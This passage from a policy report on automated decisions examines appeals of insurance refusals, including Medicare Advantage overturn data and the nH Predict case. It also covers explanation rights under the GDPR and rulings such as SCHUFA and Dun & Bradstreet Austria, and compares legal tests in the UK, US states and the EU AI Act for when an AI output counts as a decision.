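The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. Wrongly overturning a refusal loses the insurer money, while wrongly overturning an approval may lose a patient care. An insurer that trusts its software could let reviewers reverse refusals but not approvals, so that no reviewer could take away a patient's cover by mistake. Child protection has no such safe direction, because needless investigations harm families and missed ones harm children. A queue doesn't have one either, because moving one patient up makes others wait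 longer.

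## Notice and appeal: why an uncorrected output becomes final

When a reviewer signs a wrong refusal, usually only the patient is left to challenge it. The refusal stands unless the patient learns of it, understands the reason well enough to answer it, and contests it while the care would still help. The same is true for a rejected applicant or a suspended driver. If the person misses any of these steps, the organisation's records look the same as they would if the decision had been right.

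### Who gets a notice

Patients in Medicare Advantage plans have more protection than most people affected by AI tools. Their insurer must explain any refusal in a letter, and a patient who objects can have a different doctor at the company reconsider it. If that doctor also refuses, the insurer must automatically send the file to an independent reviewer. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026), a student article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes three further stages: an administrative law judge, an appeals council and a federal court. Of 863,000 appeals between 2014 and 2016, fewer than 5,000 went beyond the independent reviewer.

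People on the receiving end of the other three uses often get neither a notice nor an appeal.

| Use | How the person finds out | How they can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused claim, Medicare Advantage | A letter with reasons | Up to five stages, the second of them automatic |
| Rejected application | A refusal without reasons, or silence | Usually only by applying elsewhere |
| Flagged customer | When staff or software act; a bank may have to keep the reason secret | A complaint to the company, if it accepts them |
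| Low place in a queue | Usually never | By asking staff to look sooner |

An appeal would be practical for some of these people. If the employer with 950 unread applications let those applicants ask for a person to read theirs, and 18% did so, the same share as in the nursing-facility figures below, a recruiter would have 171 more to read. At three minutes each, that would take about nine hours. Applicants could also point out mistakes the recruiter would otherwise miss, such as software misreading the dates of a job. The employer would have to offer the appeal before it filled the post.

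People in a queue need a different remedy, because an appeal would often take longer than the wait. A patient whose scan the software did not flag gains little from a letter about the score. A date by which someone will read the scan and a phone number to call if symptoms get worse would be more useful.

### What happened when patients appealed

The best evidence on what appeals correct comes from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it covers had 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care.

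The insurers refused 12% of the requests, with rates at individual companies ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients or their clinicians appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion report, covers two more intensive kinds of care. Rehabilitation hospitals provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the refusal and appeal rates needed to follow 1,000 requests of each kind.

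| Out of 1,000 requests | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversed | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Still refused | 99 | 468 | 566 |

The 95% figure for nursing facilities made headlines, but appeals restored care to three or four times as many people per 1,000 requests in the other two settings, because insurers refused far more requests there.

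### The refusals nobody appealed

**Share of refusals reversed = share appealed × share of appeals reversed = 0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 17%**

Out of 1,000 nursing-facility refusals, patients appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171 of them. Nobody looked again at the other 820. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, depending on how many of those 820 were wrong. It would be 25% if a tenth of them were wrong and 58% if half were.

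The 95% figure covers only people who appealed, as does the "90% error rate" alleged against UnitedHealth, so neither shows how often unappealed refusals were wrong. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make unappealed refusals more likely to be correct. But some of the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would have the opposite effect.

Checking refusals whether or not anyone appealed would narrow the range. An earlier HHS OIG investigation did this for Medicare Advantage as a whole, and Ziegler reports that an estimated 13% of prior authorisation refusals met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers in the same programme reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals every year from 2019 to 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The overturn rate among appealed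 refusals can therefore be several times the error rate among all refusals.

Even the 17% is not a firm minimum, because some reversals may not correct a mistake by the insurer. According to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, the insurers' trade association AHIP says that clinics often supply information on appeal that was missing from the original request, and that some refusals are administrative, for example because a facility is outside the plan's network. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that a second review works best when there is new information. But an insurer that lacks a document can ask for it before refusing, and the patient would then not have to appeal.

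Insurers may also reverse refusals to avoid independent review. KFF points out that an insurer's public star rating suffers if the independent reviewer disagrees with it, so it may be better off giving way early even when it thinks it was right. In 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer, so its higher reversal rate supports the idea that outside review matters. A low overturn rate may therefore mean that the first decisions were good, or that the insurer had little reason to reconsider them seriously.

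HHS OIG reasonably concludes from the 95% that insurers initially refused some patients care they needed, and it worries about the refusals nobody appealed. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that, for long-term and rehabilitation hospitals, OIG's investigators said the data alone could not show how many refusals were inappropriate.

None of these figures separates refusals that involved AI from those that did not. The closest comparison involves naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. It handled half of the nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. When its refusals were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. That is not nH Predict's error rate, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for such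 requests a year earlier. The figures also cover admissions, while the lawsuit over the tool is mostly about ending stays that had already begun.

### What a successful appeal costs

Patients who win an appeal still get care late. The refusals delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and 17% of people who appealed a nursing-facility refusal waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Most wait in hospital, where they risk infections and falls and may owe a daily charge.

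For patients already in a nursing facility, the wait for an appeal can make a denial final. Carol Clemens, one of the people suing UnitedHealth, had been in a facility for ten days when she learned on 28 December 2023 that her insurer would stop paying. According to the complaint, which Ziegler summarises, she could not walk without help or say more than a few words at a time. She appealed, and the insurer refused again a day after receiving the appeal. Clemens went home on 3 January, fell three days later and had a severe brain bleed. No court has tested this account, but it shows that later stages of appeal may be of little use to someone who must leave within days.

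The low appeal rate also makes appeals a weaker deterrent. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 nursing-facility stays that would have cost $16,000 each, the average that traditional Medicare paid in 2023. At the 2024 rates, about 83 of the refusals stand, which saves the insurer about $1.3 million before it pays for whatever care those patients receive instead. It loses 95% of the appeals, but then it only has to cover 17 stays that it would have paid for if it had approved them, plus the paperwork. This doesn't prove that any insurer refuses care to save money, but appeals would do little to discourage one that did.

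Many patients don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey that Ziegler cites, 35% of people on Medicare were unsure whether they had a right to appeal, and another 7% thought they had none. Doctors can appeal for them, but among doctors who don't, many say they expect to lose or have no time.

### What a useful notice contains

A person can contest a decision only if the notice gives them something to answer. "Not medically necessary" gives a patient nothing to check. Compare this invented letter about a nursing-facility stay:

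"We will stop paying after 14 May because your therapist's notes from 10 May say you can climb stairs alone. We used those notes and your hospital records. Software that compares you with past patients set the date of this review. Dr Patel made the decision. To challenge it, call this number by 13 May and ask for a doctor."

The stated reason gives the patient something to rebut, for example by pointing out that they fell on the stairs on 11 May. The list of data lets them notice if the notes belong to someone else. Disclosing the software's role matters because Cigna could truthfully have written "a doctor approved this refusal" on every claim its doctors signed in batches. The phone number has to reach someone with the authority to change the outcome, because a caller who gets only a recorded message has no appeal in practice.

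American denial letters often fall short of this. Medicare's rules require insurers to state specific reasons, but Ziegler finds that broad wording with references to regulations has generally been enough to comply. A federal audit found that nearly half of Medicare Advantage insurers sent incorrect or incomplete letters. Ziegler proposes that CMS require reasons specific to the person and the situation. Insurers must already decide each case on the patient's own circumstances, so they should have those reasons available.

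That argument is strongest where a reviewer has studied the case, since writing down the reason then takes a minute or two. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has not formed a reason to write down, so the rule would also discourage rubber-stamping. But a language model can now use a patient's file to write a convincing personal letter after a refusal, whatever the real reason for it, so CMS would need to compare a sample of letters with the reviewers' own notes.

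American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to send an *adverse-action notice*, which must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or say that the applicant can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders, insurers and employers that act against someone because of a report from a credit or background-check agency must also name the agency and explain that the person can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

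An employer must also give the applicant the report before rejecting them, so they can correct any mistakes first. But these duties depend on where the information came from, so an employer that ranks CVs with its own software will usually owe rejected applicants no such notice. It is less clear whether a score from an outside vendor counts as a report.

### The €10 phone contract

European law gives people a broader right to an explanation, but only for certain automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out what explanation the firm owed her in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

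CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm replied that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK that the calculation gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the result that had lost CK the contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the firm had already disclosed enough. The dispute reached the European court in 2022.

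On 27 February 2025 the court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, because otherwise they cannot use their rights to give their view and contest the decision. The company must give the explanation concisely and in plain language, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

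The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In an invented example, CK might be told that her assessment would have been favourable if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This kind of explanation is short and needs no mathematics, and it can expose a bad rule as well as a wrong fact. But several changes might each have reversed the result, and a company could choose to mention the least embarrassing one. The explanation also covers only how the data produced the score. CK would still need to know what the phone company did with the score to learn whether it settled the outcome.

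The phone company itself might not have been able to explain the score. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* discusses an earlier German case in which the same court noted that a lender would probably lack this information. That is one reason the court held that the scoring firm could owe the explanation directly.

Companies covered by these rules must tell people, without being asked, that they use automated decision-making. The GDPR's explanatory text gives as examples the automatic refusal of online credit applications and online recruitment without human involvement, so an applicant in Europe rejected by software alone can have a right that most American applicants lack. Enforcing that right may take years. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the European ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna.

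### Trade secrets and fraudsters

Developers can fairly object if an explanation would let a competitor copy a model that cost millions to build. The European court ruled that the disputed material must go to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

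A useful explanation rarely requires disclosing much secret material. The patient in the invented letter, for example, needs the therapist's notes, not the software's code. CMS said in 2023 that Medicare Advantage plans must publish the coverage criteria a tool applies even if the tool is proprietary. Ziegler nevertheless cites reports of plans refusing to disclose an algorithm's output in a patient's case because it relied on "proprietary datasets".

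The objection about fraud is harder to answer, because an explanation that helps an honest person correct a mistake may help a dishonest one avoid detection. How much it helps depends on how easily someone can fake what it describes. A job applicant told that a licence was missing has to get one, but someone told that the software flags transfers above €9,000 can send €8,900. Clinics may also learn which phrases get a request approved and put them in every file, so an insurer that gives detailed reasons will have to check some of the files.

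Companies can often avoid the problem by telling people which fact they doubt, not which rule flagged it. If a company asks a driver about a detour on a particular evening, it keeps the two-mile limit secret and gives the driver a chance to mention the closed road. In a money-laundering case even that question could warn a criminal, so the argument for silence is strongest there, though it weakens once the investigation ends. When EU countries restrict these rights by law, the GDPR requires the law to provide, where relevant, for telling people about the restriction, unless doing so would defeat its purpose. Once a bank has cleared a customer, it could explain the delay if the law allowed it to reveal the earlier suspicion.

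## Legal tests for when an AI output is a decision

The phone customer in Vienna could demand an explanation of her credit score only because the law counted it as an automated decision. Elsewhere, a similar label determines whether a person gets a notice, a human review or an audited tool. Most legal tests depend on what the reviewer did, and they differ in how much a reviewer must do before the rules on automated decisions stop applying. Few depend on whether a different output would have changed the outcome.

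The tests below start with those that a small human contribution can be enough to avoid and end with one that applies however carefully a person reviews the case. Some tests trigger a ban on the practice and others only require a notice or an audit, so a broad test can still give people little protection.

### Insurers: the output may not be the only basis

CMS guidance from February 2024 lets a Medicare Advantage plan use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but the plan may not end the care based on the prediction alone. Before the plan refuses care on medical grounds, a doctor or another professional with suitable expertise must review the case. CMS proposed further rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

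Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical refusal individually and use independent judgement. The director may not "rely solely" on recommendations from any other source, which covers nurses as well as computers.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. A tool may not base its determination solely on group data, such as the average length of stay of similar patients, and may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on medical grounds. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history.

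A ban on decisions based "solely" on an AI output is weak by itself, because a doctor who glances at the hospital's covering letter and then follows the software has relied on two things. The duty to review each case and consider the patient's history is stronger, because a doctor who never opens the file cannot meet it. A regulator could check whether a doctor opened the file, and for how long, since the insurer's computer logs should show both.

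These state laws leave out many patients because federal law largely prevents state insurance rules from applying to Medicare Advantage and to the plans of large employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

### The GDPR: "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

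Courts and regulators have not accepted that an employee clicking "approve" on every output takes it outside Article 22, although a literal reading would allow this. The Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 despite Uber's two reviewers, and the later €825 million fine also rested on a lack of human intervention (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be enough, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*.

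The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change in its first draft. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament had yet to adopt one. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

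### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

In many workflows, one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The leading case on this is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved.

SCHUFA gives German businesses estimates of how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

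SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal the factors it had used or their weights, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, saying it had not established that SCHUFA had broken the German law on scoring. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

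On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, or that Article 22 can cover a refusal of credit, but SCHUFA itself had not refused OQ anything. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

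The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could have asked only the bank to explain the logic, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made. Treating the score as a decision gives SCHUFA that duty.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applied. German law had a provision on the *use* of scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it also authorised an agency to create them. The CJEU sent the case back for the German court to settle that question, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

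The words "in almost all cases" do not show the score's influence, because the bank might have refused many of the same people even if their scores had been good, perhaps because they had no income. A regulator could measure that influence better by comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, much as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky. If nearly everyone at 89.9% fails and nearly everyone at 90.1% succeeds, the score determines the outcome for applicants near that line.

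Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), welcomes the ruling but points out that a score's legal status now depends on how its buyer uses it. The same 85.96% could be a decision if a bank relies on it alone, but only a piece of information if the bank weighs it with other facts. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a future client will use the score.

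Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. The model would be the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses them. This rule would be simple to apply, and the person scored would not have to prove how a bank usually uses scores. But Article 22 also restricts decisions, so even scores that no lender relies on would need a legal exception. A duty to disclose every score, separate from Article 22, would avoid that problem.

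The same reasoning could apply to any score that one organisation calculates and another uses. If European employers reject nearly everyone a hiring tool marks "do not recommend", the recommendation is probably an automated decision by the tool's developer, even though developers often say that the employer decides. The developer would then have to explain the decision. The CJEU built on the ruling when it decided what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell a phone customer.

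### Britain: "meaningful human involvement"

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the organisation reached the decision by *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

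The new wording makes it harder to avoid the rules by using a token reviewer, but the rules themselves are more lenient. They have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, the regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An organisation may now generally automate a significant decision if it tells people about it, lets them respond to and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask. Limits remain for sensitive data, so a health insurer that uses medical records to refuse claims without meaningful review needs either the patient's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial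 public interest.

Under the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer must assess the case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. This must happen for every person, because spot checks leave everyone else with no human involvement. An employer that reads a random 50 of its 950 unread applications has still made 900 decisions by software alone. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either.

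One example in the draft is an account freeze triggered by possible fraud, which can be a significant decision. In another, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has repeatedly been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager's review counts as meaningful involvement.

The draft also separates software that evaluates someone from software that applies a rule a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The ICO considers the decision human in the second case. This makes sense for payment cards, but it could treat similar insurance refusals differently. A British insurer that refused tests by checking two codes against a list, as Cigna did, could argue that its managers made the decision when they wrote the list. An insurer that refused the same claims with a predictive model could not make that argument. The first insurer's patients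 would get no more individual attention than the second's, but they might lose the right to ask for it.

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Ministers can also make regulations on whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow or widen the test without a new Act.

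### California and New York City: replacing or assisting judgement

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision technology in September 2025. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

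An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision. The final version dropped that phrase, so it no longer covers a scoring tool when a recruiter reads every CV but gives most weight to the score. It also leaves insurance off its list of significant decisions. People affected by a covered tool get a notice before the business uses it and can ask how it reached their result. They can also opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

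New York City's hiring-tool law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion, so it includes software that strongly influences a recruiter's decision. Employers must have an independent auditor check such a tool for bias each year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The city then defined the phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, an employer might mark applicants out of 100 on three criteria, weighting experience and the interview at 35% each and the software's score at 30%, and invite those whose weighted total reaches 65. An applicant who gets 70 for both experience and the interview totals 55 if the software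 scores them 20, and 76 if it scores them 90. The software's score determines whether that applicant is invited, but the employer could argue that the law does not apply because the other two criteria each weigh slightly more.

### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in May 2024. It covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision about matters such as jobs, loans or healthcare, meaning that the system's output assisted the decision and could alter the result. The law never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. President Trump had already criticised the law in a December 2025 executive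 order, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's earlier law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending.

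The difference between "capable of altering" and "affects" matters when a tool's recommendations mostly match what its users would decide anyway. The claims team described earlier refused 95 of 100 claims unaided, 97 when the software recommended refusal, and only 20 when it recommended payment. The software was clearly capable of altering the results, but under the new wording the insurer could argue that it had affected only two claims.

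The state attorney general, who has to fill in the details, published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. The rules presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger it, which Crenshaw says "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

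The Chamber is right that agreement with a tool does not show that the tool influenced the decision. The judge in Dane County agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases where the judge never saw its recommendation. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot find out what the recruiter would have done without the score, while the employer can keep notes or hide the score from recruiters in a sample of cases. Without the presumption, an employer that kept no records would be better off than one that did.

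A different rebuttal could cause more trouble. According to Crenshaw, the draft also accepts a hard cut-off that the company applies consistently. That makes sense if a recruiter rejects everyone without a nursing licence whatever the software recommends, but not if the cut-off is on the software's own score, where the influence of the output is 1. The Chamber wants the state to go further and exclude all tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, including threshold-based eligibility checks.

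People who receive an adverse decision from a covered tool must get a plain description of the tool's role within 30 days. They can correct wrong data, but not scores or predictions, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The Chamber has asked for at least a year's delay.

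The law's exemptions remove most of the uses described in earlier sections. It does not cover activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and it counts insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on unfair discrimination by algorithms. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are exempt, and hospitals and health plans covered by federal health-privacy law are exempt except when they hire. The law also excludes software that only summarises information for a human reviewer, even if the reviewer never looks beyond the summary.

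### The EU AI Act: the purpose of the tool

The EU's AI Act mostly classifies a tool by its intended purpose, before anyone uses it. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Developers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. A recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, as the National Law Review points out. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

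Of the four uses in this report, Annex III most clearly covers filtering job applications. It also lists systems that sort emergency patients and tools that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. It includes remote biometric identification, which would cover face recognition of the kind the New Zealand supermarkets use. It includes credit scoring but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so software that freezes a bank account is generally not covered.

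Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims handling by private insurers. A model that sets someone's premium is therefore high-risk, while one that recommends refusing to cover the same person's operation is not, although the refusal may do far more harm. A public body's decision on healthcare benefits could still qualify under the entry for public services. Radiology software generally comes under the Act as part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

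Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also fit one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Converting CVs to a single format would be a narrow procedural task, and checking a recruiter's past marks for inconsistencies would be pattern detection.

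This is the strictest of the tests because its exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, however much human review there is. Scoring an applicant's likely performance at work is profiling, so an employer's ranking software stays high-risk even if recruiters often ignore its rankings.

The developer decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, and must document its reasons and register the system. In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the registration requirement, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. Without a register, outsiders would find it hard to learn which developers had exempted themselves.

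### Where the tests disagree

The following table shows whether each test would apply to one rejected job applicant when only the recruiter's use of the software's score varies. It assumes that the rules are in effect and cover the employer's location.

| Test | Nobody opens the application | Recruiter approves the rejection without reading | Recruiter reads it, but the score counts most | Recruiter reads it, and the score counts a little |
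|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Probably | Possibly, after SCHUFA | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California privacy rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York City | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumed, if the outcome matches |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second table compares the four uses. In the first, software fails to flag an urgent scan, which then waits an hour longer for a radiologist. In the second, a bank's model freezes an account for suspected fraud, and an employee looks at it the next day. In the third, a recruiter opens the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications, and the applicant is 400th. In the fourth, a private health insurer's model recommends a refusal, and a doctor signs it without opening the file.

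| Test | Unflagged scan | Frozen account | Unread application | Signed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health insurance rules | No | No | No | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Britain | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California privacy rules | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt | Yes | Mostly exempt |
| New York City | No | No | Yes | No |
| Colorado | Exempt | Exempt | Yes | Exempt |
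| EU AI Act | Yes, as a medical device | No | Yes | No |

Every general test covers the unread application. The tests differ most on the signed refusal, because American lawmakers have mostly left it to insurance law and the AI Act omits it. A European patient could rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but would first have to show that the doctor's signature was a formality. The "mostly exempt" entries for California are there because its privacy law excludes much of the data that federal law already protects in banks and hospitals.

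Laws differ on automated fraud checks, such as the one behind the frozen account. Colorado's law excludes them altogether, while the GDPR lets a country authorise them by law, but only with safeguards for the customer.

Scan prioritisation is the hardest case for tests that depend on human involvement, because a radiologist does read the scan. The harm comes from the extra wait, which nobody reviews before it happens. The ICO says that an effect on access to medical treatment can make a decision significant. It also advises organisations to apply safeguards to everybody unless they can accurately identify who will suffer significant effects. A hospital cannot do that, because if it knew which unflagged patients were urgent, it would have flagged them. Taken literally, the advice could require safeguards for everyone in the queue.

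### Letting software approve but not refuse

California's law, the Medicare Advantage rules and Medicare's WISeR pilot all require a qualified professional for a medical refusal but not for an approval.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 meet its rules, and its software classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The software immediately approves 740, including 20 that it should not have, and sends the other 260 to a doctor, who therefore reviews only the requests where a mistake could deny someone care. At ten minutes each, these reviews take about 43 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. Of the 260, 80 are valid requests that the software misjudged. A doctor who catches 60% of such mistakes approves 48 of them and wrongly refuses the other 32.

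The rule's effect depends entirely on how the doctor reviews the requests. If the doctor signs all 260 refusals, 80 patients lose care they qualify for, just as if the software had refused them. Even with a careful doctor, the software's output has considerable influence. Each of the 80 patients had a 40% chance of refusal because the software did not approve the request, and would have had no chance of refusal if it had. The insurer can expose more people to that risk by having its software approve a smaller share of requests, without ever letting it refuse one.

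If a doctor asks for 20 days of nursing care and the software approves 12, the outcome is hard to classify as an approval or a refusal. California's ban on modifying care covers this, but a rule that mentions only refusals might not. Insurers also refuse requests because a form is missing or a clinic is outside the network, and a rule about medical necessity does not require a doctor to review those refusals. Such a rule also does not cover the timing of reviews, so a forecast like nH Predict's could still create more occasions for a wrongful refusal.

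Nobody checks the 20 requests that the software wrongly approved. An insurer can estimate how common such mistakes are by having doctors review a random sample of automatic approvals afterwards, without delaying anyone's care.

The rule suits insurance because approving one patient doesn't prevent the insurer from approving another. A shop or a benefits agency can adopt the same principle by letting software clear people and requiring a person to confirm any penalty, as in the check-first workflow described earlier. A bank that must stop a transfer within seconds often can't wait for a person to confirm it. In hiring, the equivalent would be to let software invite applicants but leave rejections to a person. The recruiter with 950 unread applications would need about 48 hours to read them at three minutes each, and would still have to reject nearly all of them because there is only one job.

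## Who should answer for the result at each stage

If the best candidate was among those 950 applicants, at least four parties contributed to the rejection. The developer built the software that ranked the candidate low. The employer, as deployer, bought the software and put it into use. A manager gave the recruiter time to read only 50 applications. The recruiter, as reviewer, filled the job without opening the rest. Each can truthfully say that others also contributed to the result.

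### Blame and control

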